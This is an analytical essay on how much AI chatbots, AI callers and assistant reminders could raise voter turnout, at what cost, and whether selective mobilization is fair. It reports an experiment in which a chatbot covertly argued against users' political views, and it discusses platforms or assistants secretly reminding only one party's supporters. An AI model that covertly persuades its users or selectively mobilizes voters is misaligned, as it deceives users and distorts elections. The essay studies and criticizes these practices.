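A chatbot that is very good at getting people to act will still have little effect if few people talk to it about politics. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment about opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and an app, much like the commercial ones. They had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get familiar with it.

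The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the eight weeks from August 5 to September 28, 2026. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

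Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about 1, which could have been chance.

Much of the difference came from how rarely basic income came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about it from the chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, although they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because jobs and money come up more often than most political topics. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3%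 and abortion in 0.04%.

Low exposure was only part of the explanation. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The effect per person reached is therefore

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

or about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats suggested that they would give the chatbot more openings did hear more arguments, but they were no more persuaded.

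The weak result was probably not due to a badly written instruction, since a similar one changed opinions when people actually discussed the subject. In a separate test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of that effect remained three weeks later.

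The petition studies have the same limitation as the open conversation, because the researchers made sure the conversation took place. For a campaign or an AI company, the share of people who would ever have such a conversation is like the contact rate in canvassing, and it could be very low. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

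But mobilization has some advantages over covert persuasion. A chatbot has no reason to hide that it is reminding someone to vote, so it doesn't need to wait for the subject to come up. A company could show every user a message about the election, as Facebook did. The message can also be short. A sentence or two will rarely change someone's mind about basic income, but it may be enough for a person who already wants to vote and has forgotten the date. Resistbot's short reminder raised turnout with little or no discussion.

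But few people reply to a mass message, so an organization that gains exposure this way has conversations with only a small share of the people it reaches. The petition studies don't suggest that people who ignore a message would respond like participants who spent seven minutes discussing it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations, and people did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the experiment. Users might object less to an open, nonpartisan reminder than to hidden arguments about policy, but they might still tire of a chatbot that kept raising the election during unrelated tasks.

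## How many extra voters could AI mobilization produce?

Without a turnout experiment on modern conversational AI, any estimate has to draw on older experiments. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

extra votes = people targeted × share reached × effect per person reached.

For texts, the last two come as a single number, the effect per person targeted.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to political opinions. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, but most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, among people the researchers have already exposed to a chatbot.

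The table applies the formula to three kinds of AI mobilization. "Measured" figures come from a count or an experimental estimate. "Assumed" figures are guesses, or measured figures applied to cases the experiments did not cover.

| | People targeted | Share reached | Effect on turnout | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting drive | 1.1 million (measured, by the sender's own count) | Included in the effect | 0.22–0.58 points per person targeted (measured for ordinary cold texts, assumed for AI) | 2,400–6,400 |
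| AI callers | 1 million (assumed) | 10–12% (assumed, from what campaign professionals expect of volunteers) | 2.28 points per person reached (measured for volunteers, assumed for AI) | 2,300–2,700 |
| AI assistant | 50 million (assumed) | Included in the effect | 0.22–0.68 points per person targeted (measured for texts, assumed for an assistant) | 110,000–340,000 |

All the effects are averages from Mann and Haenschen.

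### A texting drive the size of Wisconsin's

Defend Our Courts texted 1.1 million people before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, mainly to win votes for its candidate. If it had tried to raise turnout instead, the average effect of cold texts would have given about 2,400 extra votes based on high-salience elections, or about 6,400 based on low-salience ones. These averages come from only four and six experiments, respectively, and their confidence intervals together range from 550 to 8,700 extra votes.

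The election counts as low-salience, which favors the higher figure, but the effect also depends heavily on who gets the texts. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes two letter campaigns before an earlier election to the same court. One raised turnout by 0.6 points among people whose turnout was 33% without a letter. The other went to people whose turnout was already 69%, and its estimated effect was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The letters also differed, so the recipients' usual turnout may not explain the whole gap. Still, a texting drive aimed at regular voters could easily fall below the range in the table. An effect of 0.1 points would produce 1,100 votes.

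The conversations would account for few of these votes. More than 10,000 people replied to the Wisconsin texts. If each exchange worked as well as a volunteer's phone call in a low-salience election, which raises turnout by 3.62 points, the conversations would produce about 360 votes. That estimate may be too high, because some people may have written back just to stop the messages. Deseret News (2026) describes the replies as conversations, but Wisconsin Public Radio reported only that 10,000 people "responded."

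The 360 votes should not be added to the 2,400 to 6,400, because the averages for texts already include people who replied. The AI contributes only the difference between the effect of its answers and the effect of whatever those people would otherwise have received, such as a link, a staff member's reply or nothing.

To produce as many votes as the texts themselves, 10,000 conversations would have to raise turnout by 24 to 64 percentage points among the people who had them. No method in the turnout literature comes close to that. A better chatbot therefore can't make up for a 1% reply rate, but a higher reply rate would add a meaningful number of votes. If the reply rate were 5–10%, as Vector Political described to NPR, and every reply led to a conversation as effective as a volunteer's call, the conversations would produce 2,000 to 4,000 votes.

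The Wisconsin drive has no published control group to check these figures against, but a simple experiment could measure what the AI adds. A campaign would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign half of those who replied to a conversation with the AI and the other half to a standard answer. With 10,000 replies, this would probably detect an effect as large as a volunteer call has. If the campaign randomized before sending the first text, it would need tens of millions of people in each group, because the 99% who never replied would dilute the difference.

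### AI callers as good as volunteers

If an AI could hold a phone conversation as well as a volunteer, and a campaign used it to call a million people before a midterm, between 100,000 and 120,000 would answer. The calls would raise turnout among those who answered by an average of 2.28 percentage points, adding 2,300 to 2,700 votes. In a low-salience election, they would add 3,600 to 4,300.

This assumes that people would answer an AI's calls and listen as they do for volunteers. If they responded as they do to paid callers, the AI would produce only about 440 votes per million people called before a midterm.

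A recorded message might work as well as a fluent AI. At the rate Kling and Stratmann found, recorded calls would produce 3,000 votes per million people. Their experiment covered different voters from the volunteer experiments, so comparing the two tells us little. Still, the result suggests that a campaign should test an AI caller against a recording before paying for AI conversations.

AI would mostly help campaigns contact more people. A campaign with enough volunteers for 20,000 calls could use AI to make a million, if the law on AI-voiced calls allowed it. Even if each call worked no better than before, the campaign would gain votes from people it would not otherwise have called.

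### An assistant that reminds 50 million users

Companies that run AI assistants already have an audience. If one of these companies reminded 50 million American adults to vote in a midterm, and the reminder worked as well as a cold text, turnout would rise by 110,000 votes. If it worked as well as a warm text, turnout would rise by 340,000. The second figure is much less certain because the average effect of warm texts is estimated very imprecisely.

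As a rough check, the direct effects measured in Facebook's 2010 and 2012 experiments would produce 195,000 and 120,000 extra votes among 50 million people, both in the lower half of the range.

If an assistant's reminder raised turnout by 1.8 points, as Mann found Resistbot's did, it would bring out 900,000 more people. But people use a general-purpose assistant for things like recipes and spreadsheets, and many of them are less interested in politics than Resistbot's users.

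The estimate assumes that the company shows the reminder to everyone. If only half of the 50 million opened the app in the days before the election, a message inside it would produce about half as many votes. A phone notification would reach more of them but would also be more intrusive.

The gain would be far smaller if the assistant waited for users to ask about the election, as the main companies' assistants mostly did in 2026. Stanford Impact Labs cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections. If the same share of the 50 million asked, the total would fall to between 11,000 and 51,000 votes. It could be even lower, since people who ask about an election are more likely to vote anyway. Requests for a voting recommendation are also rare. They made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic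 figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

Whether an assistant reminds all its users to vote therefore affects turnout much more than how well it talks. Only a handful of companies can make that decision, while any campaign can pay to send text messages.

### What an extra vote would cost

Chen and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to estimate what AI persuasion costs, though they measured opinions rather than turnout. In their first experiment, some participants talked to a version of Claude that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. A second experiment covered three issues and replaced the long video with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no consistent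 advantage.

The researchers then worked out what it would cost to get people into such a conversation:

- Ordinary ads on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With the cost of running the AI, each conversation came to $3.68.
- Ads offering $1 for a conversation brought the cost down to $2.64.
- Recruiting people through the survey site Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation.

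If a conversation persuades 5% of people in the long run, the cost per persuaded person is 20 times the cost per conversation, or $48 to $74. Chen and colleagues estimate that a conventional video ad costs $100 per persuaded person. They assume that showing an ad once costs 5 cents and that its real-world effect is 1% of the effect in their survey, because viewers normally pay less attention.

That comparison is unfair to the ads. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the ads' survey effect would remain outside the survey, and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of persuading someone with an ad to about $7. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect, though they acknowledge that people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta. If slightly more than 2% of the ads' survey effect remained,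 ads would be cheaper than the chatbot under all three recruitment methods. The study therefore does not establish that AI is the cheaper way to persuade people.

Its figures on exposure are more useful. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. That is about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin, even though these people were offered money. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited all of them and persuaded 5% would gain 5,500 people.

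If a conversation at the same price of $2.39 to $3.68 worked as well as a volunteer's call, each extra vote would cost roughly $66 to $161, depending on the recruitment method and how prominent the election is. Vote.org's ordinary texts cost about $86 per extra vote, so buying ads to start conversations with strangers is unlikely to save a campaign money.

Adding AI to a texting program is a better deal. Vote.org's figures imply a total cost of about 22 cents per person targeted. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run the AI, so 10,000 conversations would cost $500. If those conversations produced 360 votes, each vote would cost about $1.40. With a tenth of that effect, each would cost about $14, which is still cheap. A company like Convos presumably charges more than the cost of running the model, but a campaign that is already texting could reasonably buy the service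 even for a small gain in votes.

The larger saving would come from replacing paid workers. If AI cut the full cost of a texting program from 22 cents to 10 cents per person, an extra vote would cost $17 to $45 instead of $38 to $100. Each text would have the same effect, but a campaign could reach more than twice as many people for the same money.

### Why petition results don't carry over to voting

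In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. If turnout rose by the same amounts among everyone texted in Wisconsin, there would be 141,000 and 217,000 extra votes. But the participants in the experiments were paid to have the conversation, and only 10,000 people replied in Wisconsin. If the effects applied only to those 10,000, there would be about 1,300 and 2,000 extra votes.

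Even those figures are probably much too high. Participants could sign easily and at once, while voting takes more effort and may be weeks away. The effects of conversations also fade. The 13-point change in opinion that Chen and colleagues measured shrank to about 5 points after a month. In the experiments that compared AI with canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. A resolution to vote might last longer than an opinion about tuition, but these studies provide no evidence that it would.

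Signing a petition and voting also differ in how many willing people are left to mobilize. Participants had only just been given a petition, so the AI could gain a signature from anyone who liked the cause. In an election, the most willing citizens vote without help, so a campaign can gain votes only from people who would otherwise have stayed home, and most of them need more than being asked.

### What could make the estimates too low

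People may respond better to an assistant they already use. In high-salience elections, warm texts have about three times the average effect of cold ones, though they also go to people who care enough about a cause to sign up. There is little direct evidence on trust in chatbots. In Velez and colleagues' experiment on covert persuasion, the effect on opinions was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

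Follow-up could also help. Tom Carroll of Convos told Deseret News that anyone his company texts can reply until the campaign ends. An AI can also send a reminder when the polls open, and some evidence suggests that timing matters. Velez and colleagues found an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall average, among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument within a day of the final survey. The researchers caution that people's own behavior determined who was in this group, so recency may not be the cause.

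Help with registration could reach people whom a reminder to vote can't. According to *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Rhode Island listed 43,766 people, 6% of its registered voters, as inactive because official mail to them had come back undelivered. Ohio planned to remove 158,587 registrations in 2024. Some of those people had presumably moved away or died, but others may still have wanted to vote. An assistant that knew they had changed address could tell them to update their registration in time. The estimates in the table leave out any such gain because most turnout experiments start with people who are already registered.

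Cheaper mobilization may matter most in small elections. A school board candidate can rarely afford a phone bank, and many voters in such races hear from no campaign. Cold texts also work better in these low-profile elections. If AI made mobilization cheap enough for thousands of local campaigns, the total gain in voters could exceed the gain in a Senate race.

### What could make them too high

Some states require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, which might make voters less willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues had the chatbot claim to be human with some participants and admit to being an AI with others, and it was equally persuasive either way. But these people had already agreed to take part in a study. Disclosure in an opening text could still reduce the number who reply, which the experiment didn't measure.

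Fatigue is a more serious problem because it affects how well the text itself works. Mann and Haenschen warn that many of the texting experiments are several years old, from a time when texts were less central to communication. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes texting cheaper, campaigns will probably send more, which could make every text less effective, including those that people write.

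Voters will never see some of the texts a campaign sends. Campaigns & Elections reported that companies such as Apple have introduced features that can filter solicitations out of a user's main inbox. If filters hid half of a campaign's messages, a drive that would have produced 2,400 votes would produce about 1,200. The texting company's delivery figures might not show that the messages were hidden.

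Competition would shrink the gains further, because each new message to the same voter adds less turnout, as the second text did in Georgia's 2018 runoff. CBS News found a growing number of campaigns using AI texting before the 2026 midterms, and rivals often want to reach the same voters. If ten campaigns each texted the same million people before a midterm, ten separate estimates of 2,200 votes would add up to 22,000, but the real total would probably be much smaller. Votes gained by opposing sides may also partly cancel out in the result.

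## Who would be brought to the polls, and is it fair to choose them?

Enos and Fowler point out that regular voters in the United States tend to be older, whiter and wealthier than other citizens. Turnout inequality is the over-representation of these regular voters among the people who vote. A texting drive that adds 2,400 voters could reduce or increase this inequality, depending on who those voters are.

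The difference can affect policy, because politicians have more reason to listen to people who vote. Weisstanner and Jensen (2024), in *Political mobilisation and socioeconomic inequality in policy congruence*, note that parties' positions often fit the preferences of well-off voters better than those of poorer voters. They argue that high turnout and strong trade unions narrow the gap by forcing parties to pay attention to disadvantaged people.

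### Whom does a reminder move?

Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009) argued in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?* that campaigns can move only people who are close to indifferent between voting and staying home. A visit that makes voting slightly more satisfying can bring out someone who was just short of deciding to vote, but it has no effect on whether someone votes if they were going to anyway or would have needed a much bigger push.

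Who a mobilization campaign brings to the polls depends on the election. In a presidential race, regular voters turn out without help, while occasional voters are wavering. In a quiet local election, occasional voters aren't close to voting, and even regular voters may not bother. Arceneaux and Nickerson's reanalysis of 11 canvassing experiments fits this pattern, since visits raised turnout among unlikely voters more in prominent elections than in quiet ones. AI could make mobilization affordable in small races, but if texts work the same way as visits, it would mostly bring out people who already vote fairly often.

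Enos, Fowler and Vavreck reached a more general and more pessimistic conclusion in *Increasing Inequality* (2014). The published study covers 24 experiments and 1.2 million people. An earlier version, in Fowler's doctoral dissertation, covers 26 treatments and gives more detail. For each experiment, the researchers used the control group to estimate how likely every person was to vote without any contact, based on age, past voting and whatever else the records contained. They then fitted the equation

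turnout = α + β × treatment + γ × propensity + δ × treatment × propensity + ε,

where treatment is 1 for people assigned to be contacted and 0 for the control group, and propensity is measured in standard deviations from the average. Here β is the effect on someone with average propensity, and δ is how much the effect grows with each standard deviation. A positive δ means that the drive moved likely voters more than unlikely ones.

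In the combined data, the drives raised turnout by 3.3 percentage points among people with an average likelihood of voting. The effect grew by 0.4 points with each standard deviation increase in that likelihood, so it was about 4.1 points among people two standard deviations above the average and 2.5 points among people two below it. Of the 26 treatments, 18 had a larger effect on likely voters than on unlikely ones, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Only two had a significantly larger effect on unlikely voters.

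This is partly because likely voters are easier to reach. In New Haven, people whose propensity to vote was one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to speak to a canvasser and 12 points more likely to answer the phone.

But who counts as a "likely" voter depends on the election. In the Michigan experiment with the Neighbors letter, the average person had an estimated 30% chance of voting in the August primary, with a standard deviation of 13 points. By the researchers' equation, the letter raised turnout by 11.2 points among people two standard deviations above the average, who had about a 56% chance of voting, and by 4.8 points among people two standard deviations below it, who had about a 4% chance. The people who responded most were likely voters by the standards of a low-turnout primary, but they were also close to undecided about whether to vote, as Arceneaux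 and Nickerson would have predicted.

A larger analysis supports that reading. Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, collected individual records from 122 experiments with 256 treatments. They sorted people into five bands by their estimated chance of voting, from 0–20% to 80–100%, so they didn't have to assume a linear relationship. Effects were largest in the middle bands. Campaigns reached more people in each higher band, but contact raised turnout least among people near the top, who had little room to improve. This pattern appeared only in American experiments, so it isn't universal.

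### How equal effects can reduce inequality

Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also argue that a drive need not increase inequality even if it moves likely voters more. They imagine an electorate in which half of all citizens have only a 10% chance of voting, and a drive that raises everyone's turnout by 6 percentage points.

| Chance of voting without the drive | Share of eligible citizens | Turnout without the drive | Turnout with the drive | Share of voters without the drive | Share of voters with the drive |
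|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 50% | 10% | 16% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 20–40% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 40–60% | 15% | 50% | 56% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| 60–80% | 10% | 70% | 76% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| 80–100% | 5% | 90% | 96% | 15.0% | 13.3% |

The gap in turnout between the top and bottom groups is 80 points before and after the drive, so Enos and colleagues' test would call it neutral. Yet the group least likely to vote grows from a sixth of the voters to more than a fifth. Its turnout rises from 10% to 16%, which is 60% more votes, while the total number of votes rises by only 20%, from 30 to 36 per hundred citizens. In general, a group's share of the voters grows if

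effect on the group ÷ the group's usual turnout > average effect ÷ average turnout.

The researchers summarize the whole distribution with a turnout Gini, adapted from the usual measure of income inequality. It is zero when each group's share of voters equals its share of eligible citizens. In the example, the index falls from 0.42 to 0.35.

Inequality in turnout can fall even if likely voters respond more. If the effect in the same electorate rises steadily from 2 percentage points in the group least likely to vote to 4 in the group most likely to vote, the Gini coefficient still falls from 0.42 to 0.40. (The researchers' slides give these two figures in the wrong order.) The coefficient rises to 0.44 if a drive has no effect on the two groups least likely to vote and adds 5 points in each of the others.

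By this standard, even the Neighbors letter may have made the electorate more equal. Enos and Fowler put its effect on the least likely voters at about 2 points. That raises a 4% chance of voting by half, while votes rose by 27% in the whole sample and by roughly a fifth among the likeliest voters. This calculation is rough, but it shows that much of the dispute is about what inequality means. Enos and colleagues measure whom a drive helps most. The Gini measures who ends up voting, which is a better guide to whose votes politicians will need.

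Across the 256 treatments, the Gini fell on average. It fell more outside the United States, and more where inequality was already high. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also found that more effective drives reduced inequality more. Each additional point of turnout went with a further drop of 0.3 to 0.4 in the Gini, on a scale of 0 to 100. At that rate, a text that raises turnout by a quarter of a point would lower the Gini by about 0.1, so one mass texting program will not make an electorate much more or less equal.

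The study has grown to 150 experiments since those slides. Foos (2025) presented this version, *Differential Mobilisation and Turnout Inequality*, in Oxford in November 2025. It has the same main findings and includes a formal proof that drives with equal effects can reduce inequality. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. Its conclusion is more convincing than the older one because it uses far more data and measures the makeup of the electorate directly. But it provides little evidence about unregistered citizens, whom most American experiments leave out.

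### Texts to young Finns, and their effect at home

Finland and Sweden register citizens automatically, so experiments there can include people whom an American voter file would leave out. Hirvonen and colleagues estimated each young Finn's chance of voting, then measured how their text messages affected turnout in the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter. One statistical model showed turnout rising by 2.0 percentage points in the bottom quarter and 1.2 in the middle. Another, designed to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, showed gains of 0.6 points at the bottom and 1.5 in the middle. Neither showed a gain at the top, but because the models disagree about the other two groups, it is unclear whether the least likely voters or those in the middle gained more.

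These estimates used characteristics such as sex, education and the mother's income, but not past voting. The pattern looked different when the researchers split the sample by past voting. The texts raised turnout by 2.8 points among people who had voted in the 2021 municipal elections, but by only 0.6 points among those who had not. Hirvonen and colleagues conclude that the texts worked best on people who are interested in voting but belong to groups that seldom vote. Relative to their usual turnout, past voters and past nonvoters both gained around 5%, so the balance between them hardly changed.

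Turnout among people who lived with the recipients rose by 1.4 points on average, mainly among those less likely to vote. The estimated increase was 1.8 points for people aged 50 and over and 1.0 for younger people, though the difference could be due to chance. A campaign that texts young people to close the age gap may therefore also get their parents to vote, which would narrow the gap less than the effect on the young recipients alone.

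In the Swedish experiment before the 2019 European election, texts also had about twice the average effect on people with less than a 40% chance of voting. But when one member of a household got a text, others in the household who were equally unlikely to vote became about half a percentage point less likely to vote. The drop came entirely from texts sent at lunchtime.

The researchers had not expected this and speculate that some recipients voted early and alone instead of taking a reluctant partner along on Election Day. A chatbot that helps people plan an early vote could have the same side effect. It might avoid the problem by asking who else is coming, but nobody has tested that.

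*Can Governments Use Get Out The Vote Letters to Solve Europe's Turnout Crisis?* reports a similar direct effect from official letters, which raised turnout slightly, mostly among people who were unlikely to vote, and so made participation more equal.

### Whom would AI reach?

There is no comparable evidence for AI, so much of what follows is inference from surveys and older experiments. The best figures on who might ask a chatbot about an election come from a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered American voters, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026). Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among people under 35 and 8% among those over 65, and 21% among voters of color and 12% among white voters. It was slightly higher for men than for women.

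Young people and people of color are underrepresented among American voters, so an assistant that reminded all its users to vote might make the electorate somewhat more equal. An assistant that only answered questions would probably do less, because the people who ask are likely to be the more interested members of each group. In one poll, only 9% of those who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress expected to ask a chatbot. The poll recruited people through online ads and texts and excluded anyone who wasn't registered to vote.

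In *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?*, Hoffmann surveyed 1,200 people in Germany in January 2026 to study whether people who use chatbots for politics vote more. If they do, this could simply be because they care more about politics.

Campaign chatbots are a different case because the campaign chooses whom to text. Visits and calls favor likely voters partly because those voters are more likely to answer the door or the phone, but a text doesn't depend on anyone answering. The only texting experiment in Enos and colleagues' collection had a slightly smaller effect on likely voters than on unlikely ones, though that could be chance. The conversation that follows a text may favor interested people, since they have to choose to reply, but nobody has published a profile of those who do. In a drive where 1% of recipients reply, however, the conversations can't change the makeup of the electorate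 much.

Who is brought to the polls depends heavily on whom a campaign can contact. In a Finnish study, a contractor found cellphone numbers for only 18.2% of the young people it searched for. The people it found included a smaller share of women and immigrants, and had higher incomes, than everyone of the same age in the municipalities studied. American campaigns also select whom to contact. Those that can see who has voted before have a reason to spend their money on those people and skip the rest. Ross and Spencer (2024), in *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence*, argue that voting records and microtargeting have contributed to the turnout gap between rich and poor.

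Cheaper contact could weaken that reason. If a conversation costs five cents, a campaign can afford to approach people it would never have sent a volunteer to see. But it will still start with the people it expects to yield the most votes, and it may message them several times before contacting anyone else.

AI has the clearest chance of reaching people whom older methods missed when the barrier was language. The Finnish texts went out only in Finnish and Swedish, although permanent residents could vote in the county elections whatever their citizenship. Among people with an immigrant background, the estimated effect was −0.9 points, but that estimate comes from fewer than 2,000 people and is compatible with no effect or a small gain. Still, a reminder can't do much for someone who can't read it, so a chatbot that can reply in any language helps only if the opening text is also in one the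 recipient understands.

It is also unclear whether one party would benefit more from the technology. Most of the documented cases involve Democrats or groups aligned with them, including the Wisconsin drive and Parsi's campaign in West Virginia. But a few news stories can't show which party uses AI texting more, and no one seems to have published a count. A party that refused to use it on principle would probably lose little at present, because so few people reply.

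### What one side could gain

In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a social network that practiced selective mobilization. Its owner prefers one candidate, so the company predicts from users' activity whom they support and shows a voting reminder, like the one Facebook tested in 2010, only to that candidate's likely supporters. Every reminder is accurate, so no one who sees it has reason to complain about its content.

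Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, provide a way to estimate how much this could matter. They wrote about laws that make voting easier or harder, and showed that the effect on an election depends on how many people a law targets, how much it changes their turnout and how heavily they favor one party. Applied to reminders, the same reasoning gives

net gain in votes = people targeted × effect on turnout × (2*a* − 1),

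where *a* is the share of the extra voters who support the sender's side. The last term is there because each extra voter for the other side cancels one of the sender's.

Suppose a campaign in a state with a million eligible voters reminds 200,000 of them to vote and raises their turnout by half a percentage point, which is near the top of the range for cold texts. That adds 1,000 voters. If they split 60–40 in favor of the campaign's candidate, the net gain is 200 votes, or 0.02% of eligible voters. With perfect targeting, all 1,000 would vote for the candidate, and the net gain would be 0.1%. If half of eligible voters turn out, these gains are 0.04% and 0.2% of the votes cast.

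AI may help a partisan campaign most by improving its targeting, which can increase the net gain in votes without a better message. If a chatbot's conversations or a company's data raised the share of supporters among 1,000 extra voters from 60% to 90%, the net gain would quadruple, from 200 votes to 800. The campaign would also have less reason to fear mobilizing its opponents. This is an inference, and there is no good public evidence on how accurately chatbots can identify supporters. But it fits the petition studies' finding that AI conversations mostly get signatures from people who already agree with the cause.

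The total number of votes gained remains small. Grimmer and Hersh note that the Republican candidate won Arizona by more than 90,000 votes in the 2016 presidential election. If each reminder raised a supporter's chance of voting by half a percentage point, then even with perfect targeting his opponent would have had to remind 18 million supporters to make up the difference, more than twice the state's population. Reminders could still change the winner where the margin is a few hundred votes, but no one can be sure in advance which races will be that close.

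A company with a very large audience could gain more. Suppose 52% of an assistant's 50 million users prefer one party, and a reminder raises turnout by 0.22 points. If the company reminds everyone, it adds 110,000 votes, and that party gains a net 4,400. If it reminds only the party's 26 million supporters, it adds about 57,000 votes, all for that party. The company sends about half as many messages, and the party's advantage is 13 times as large. But those votes would be spread across the whole country, and many would be cast in places where the result was never in doubt.

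The example also shows why treating everyone alike is not perfectly neutral. Any audience leans a little one way, and people can respond differently to the same message. When Endres and Panagopoulos (2021) sent voters postcards about photo identification rules, turnout rose among some Democrats but not significantly among Republicans.

A large gain in turnout can have almost no partisan effect, however. Orange County, California, automatically updates the registration of voters who move within the county. The policy raised movers' turnout by about 6 percentage points, but movers had nearly the same party balance as everyone else, and Grimmer and Hersh estimate that Republicans gained 0.006 percentage points of the vote. An AI assistant that reminded people to update their registration after a move could similarly help many of them vote without giving either party much of an advantage.

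Helping unlikely voters does not automatically help Democrats either. In surveys from 2008, Enos and colleagues found that each standard-deviation increase in voting propensity was associated with about $6,000 more in family income and roughly 4 points less support for raising the minimum wage. Party identification differed by only about a hundredth of the distance between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican. The parties' supporters have changed since then, so even the direction of that difference may not hold today.

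### When parties choose, and when platforms do

Parties have always called their own supporters, and this doesn't seem to wrong anyone. The people who get a reminder lose nothing. A Republican isn't entitled to a call from the Democratic Party's volunteers, and her own party can call her. Everyone understands that a campaign wants to win. Enos and Fowler report that the Obama and Romney campaigns each made around 200 million voter contacts in 2012, so neither side's supporters were ignored.

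This defense depends on rivals being able to respond. Even if they can, competition can even out the contest between parties but does nothing for people whom both parties ignore. If Ross and Spencer are right, voting data gives all campaigns the same reason to pass over the poor. Two equally strong campaigns could cancel out each other's gains and still leave voters richer, on average, than the population.

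That would be a serious fault to anyone who thinks democracy requires political equality. Enos and colleagues quote the political theorist Robert Dahl, who called political equality "the fundamental premise of democracy." They also cite political scientists, including Arend Lijphart in 1997, who regard higher turnout as good for equality. On this view, elected officials owe equal consideration to every citizen's interests, but are less likely to give it to people who never vote. No individual party has a duty to fix this, but nonpartisan groups and governments have a good reason to concentrate on people who seldom vote.

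Such a group also chooses whom to encourage, and its choice may favor one party. I don't think that makes the choice unfair. A group that contacts young renters because few of them vote has a different purpose from one that contacts them because they vote Democratic, even if the two lists look alike. Outsiders can't observe a group's motives, but they can check whom it leaves out. If it says it wants to help underrepresented citizens but leaves out poor rural areas that vote Republican, its explanation is doubtful. A group that mobilizes selectively under a nonpartisan name also withholds information recipients would want, since they may think it is encouraging everyone.

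Zittrain's platform can't use the parties' defense. It doesn't present itself as a contestant in the election, so users have no reason to be wary. A rival candidate can't respond the same way, because no campaign has a free daily channel to tens of millions of people. The platform's choice of whom to remind is also very hard to see, because each user sees only their own screen and someone who gets no reminder has nothing to notice.

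Newspapers have endorsed candidates for generations without having to give both sides equal space, and a platform's owners also have a right to act on their political views. But readers can see an endorsement and discount it, and the other candidate can reply. If a platform announced that it would remind only one party's supporters to vote, much of the objection about secrecy would disappear. Users could leave, and the other party could spend more on its own reminders. The company would still have an advantage that came from people using its product for other purposes. I think using that advantage would still be unfair, though less so than using it in secret.

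The small size of the effect is not much of a defense either, although it does mean that fears of a company picking presidents at will are exaggerated. An election official who mailed polling-place notices only to one party's voters would be doing wrong even if the race was decided by 20 points. The comparison is weaker because a platform is not an election office, but it gets stronger as more people rely on assistants to tell them when and where to vote.

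The simplest fair policy for a large platform or assistant is to give every eligible user the same reminder at the same stage of the election. The company can still leave out a small random group to measure the effect, as Facebook did, because it doesn't choose that group by politics. It can also offer the reminder in more languages, since that lets more people use the same information. It could publish how many reminders it showed by state, age group and type of area, so that outsiders would have some chance of spotting bias.

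AI makes even this policy harder to carry out, because a company could end up choosing whom to remind without meaning to. Suppose an assistant learns from users' reactions when a reminder is welcome. People interested in politics will tap on it, and others will dismiss it. Software designed to please its users would then remind the first group more often and gradually stop reminding the second. The assistant would be favoring likely voters even though nobody at the company had decided to, and if interest in an election ran higher in one party, it would also favor that party.

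## What makes an influence on voters manipulative?

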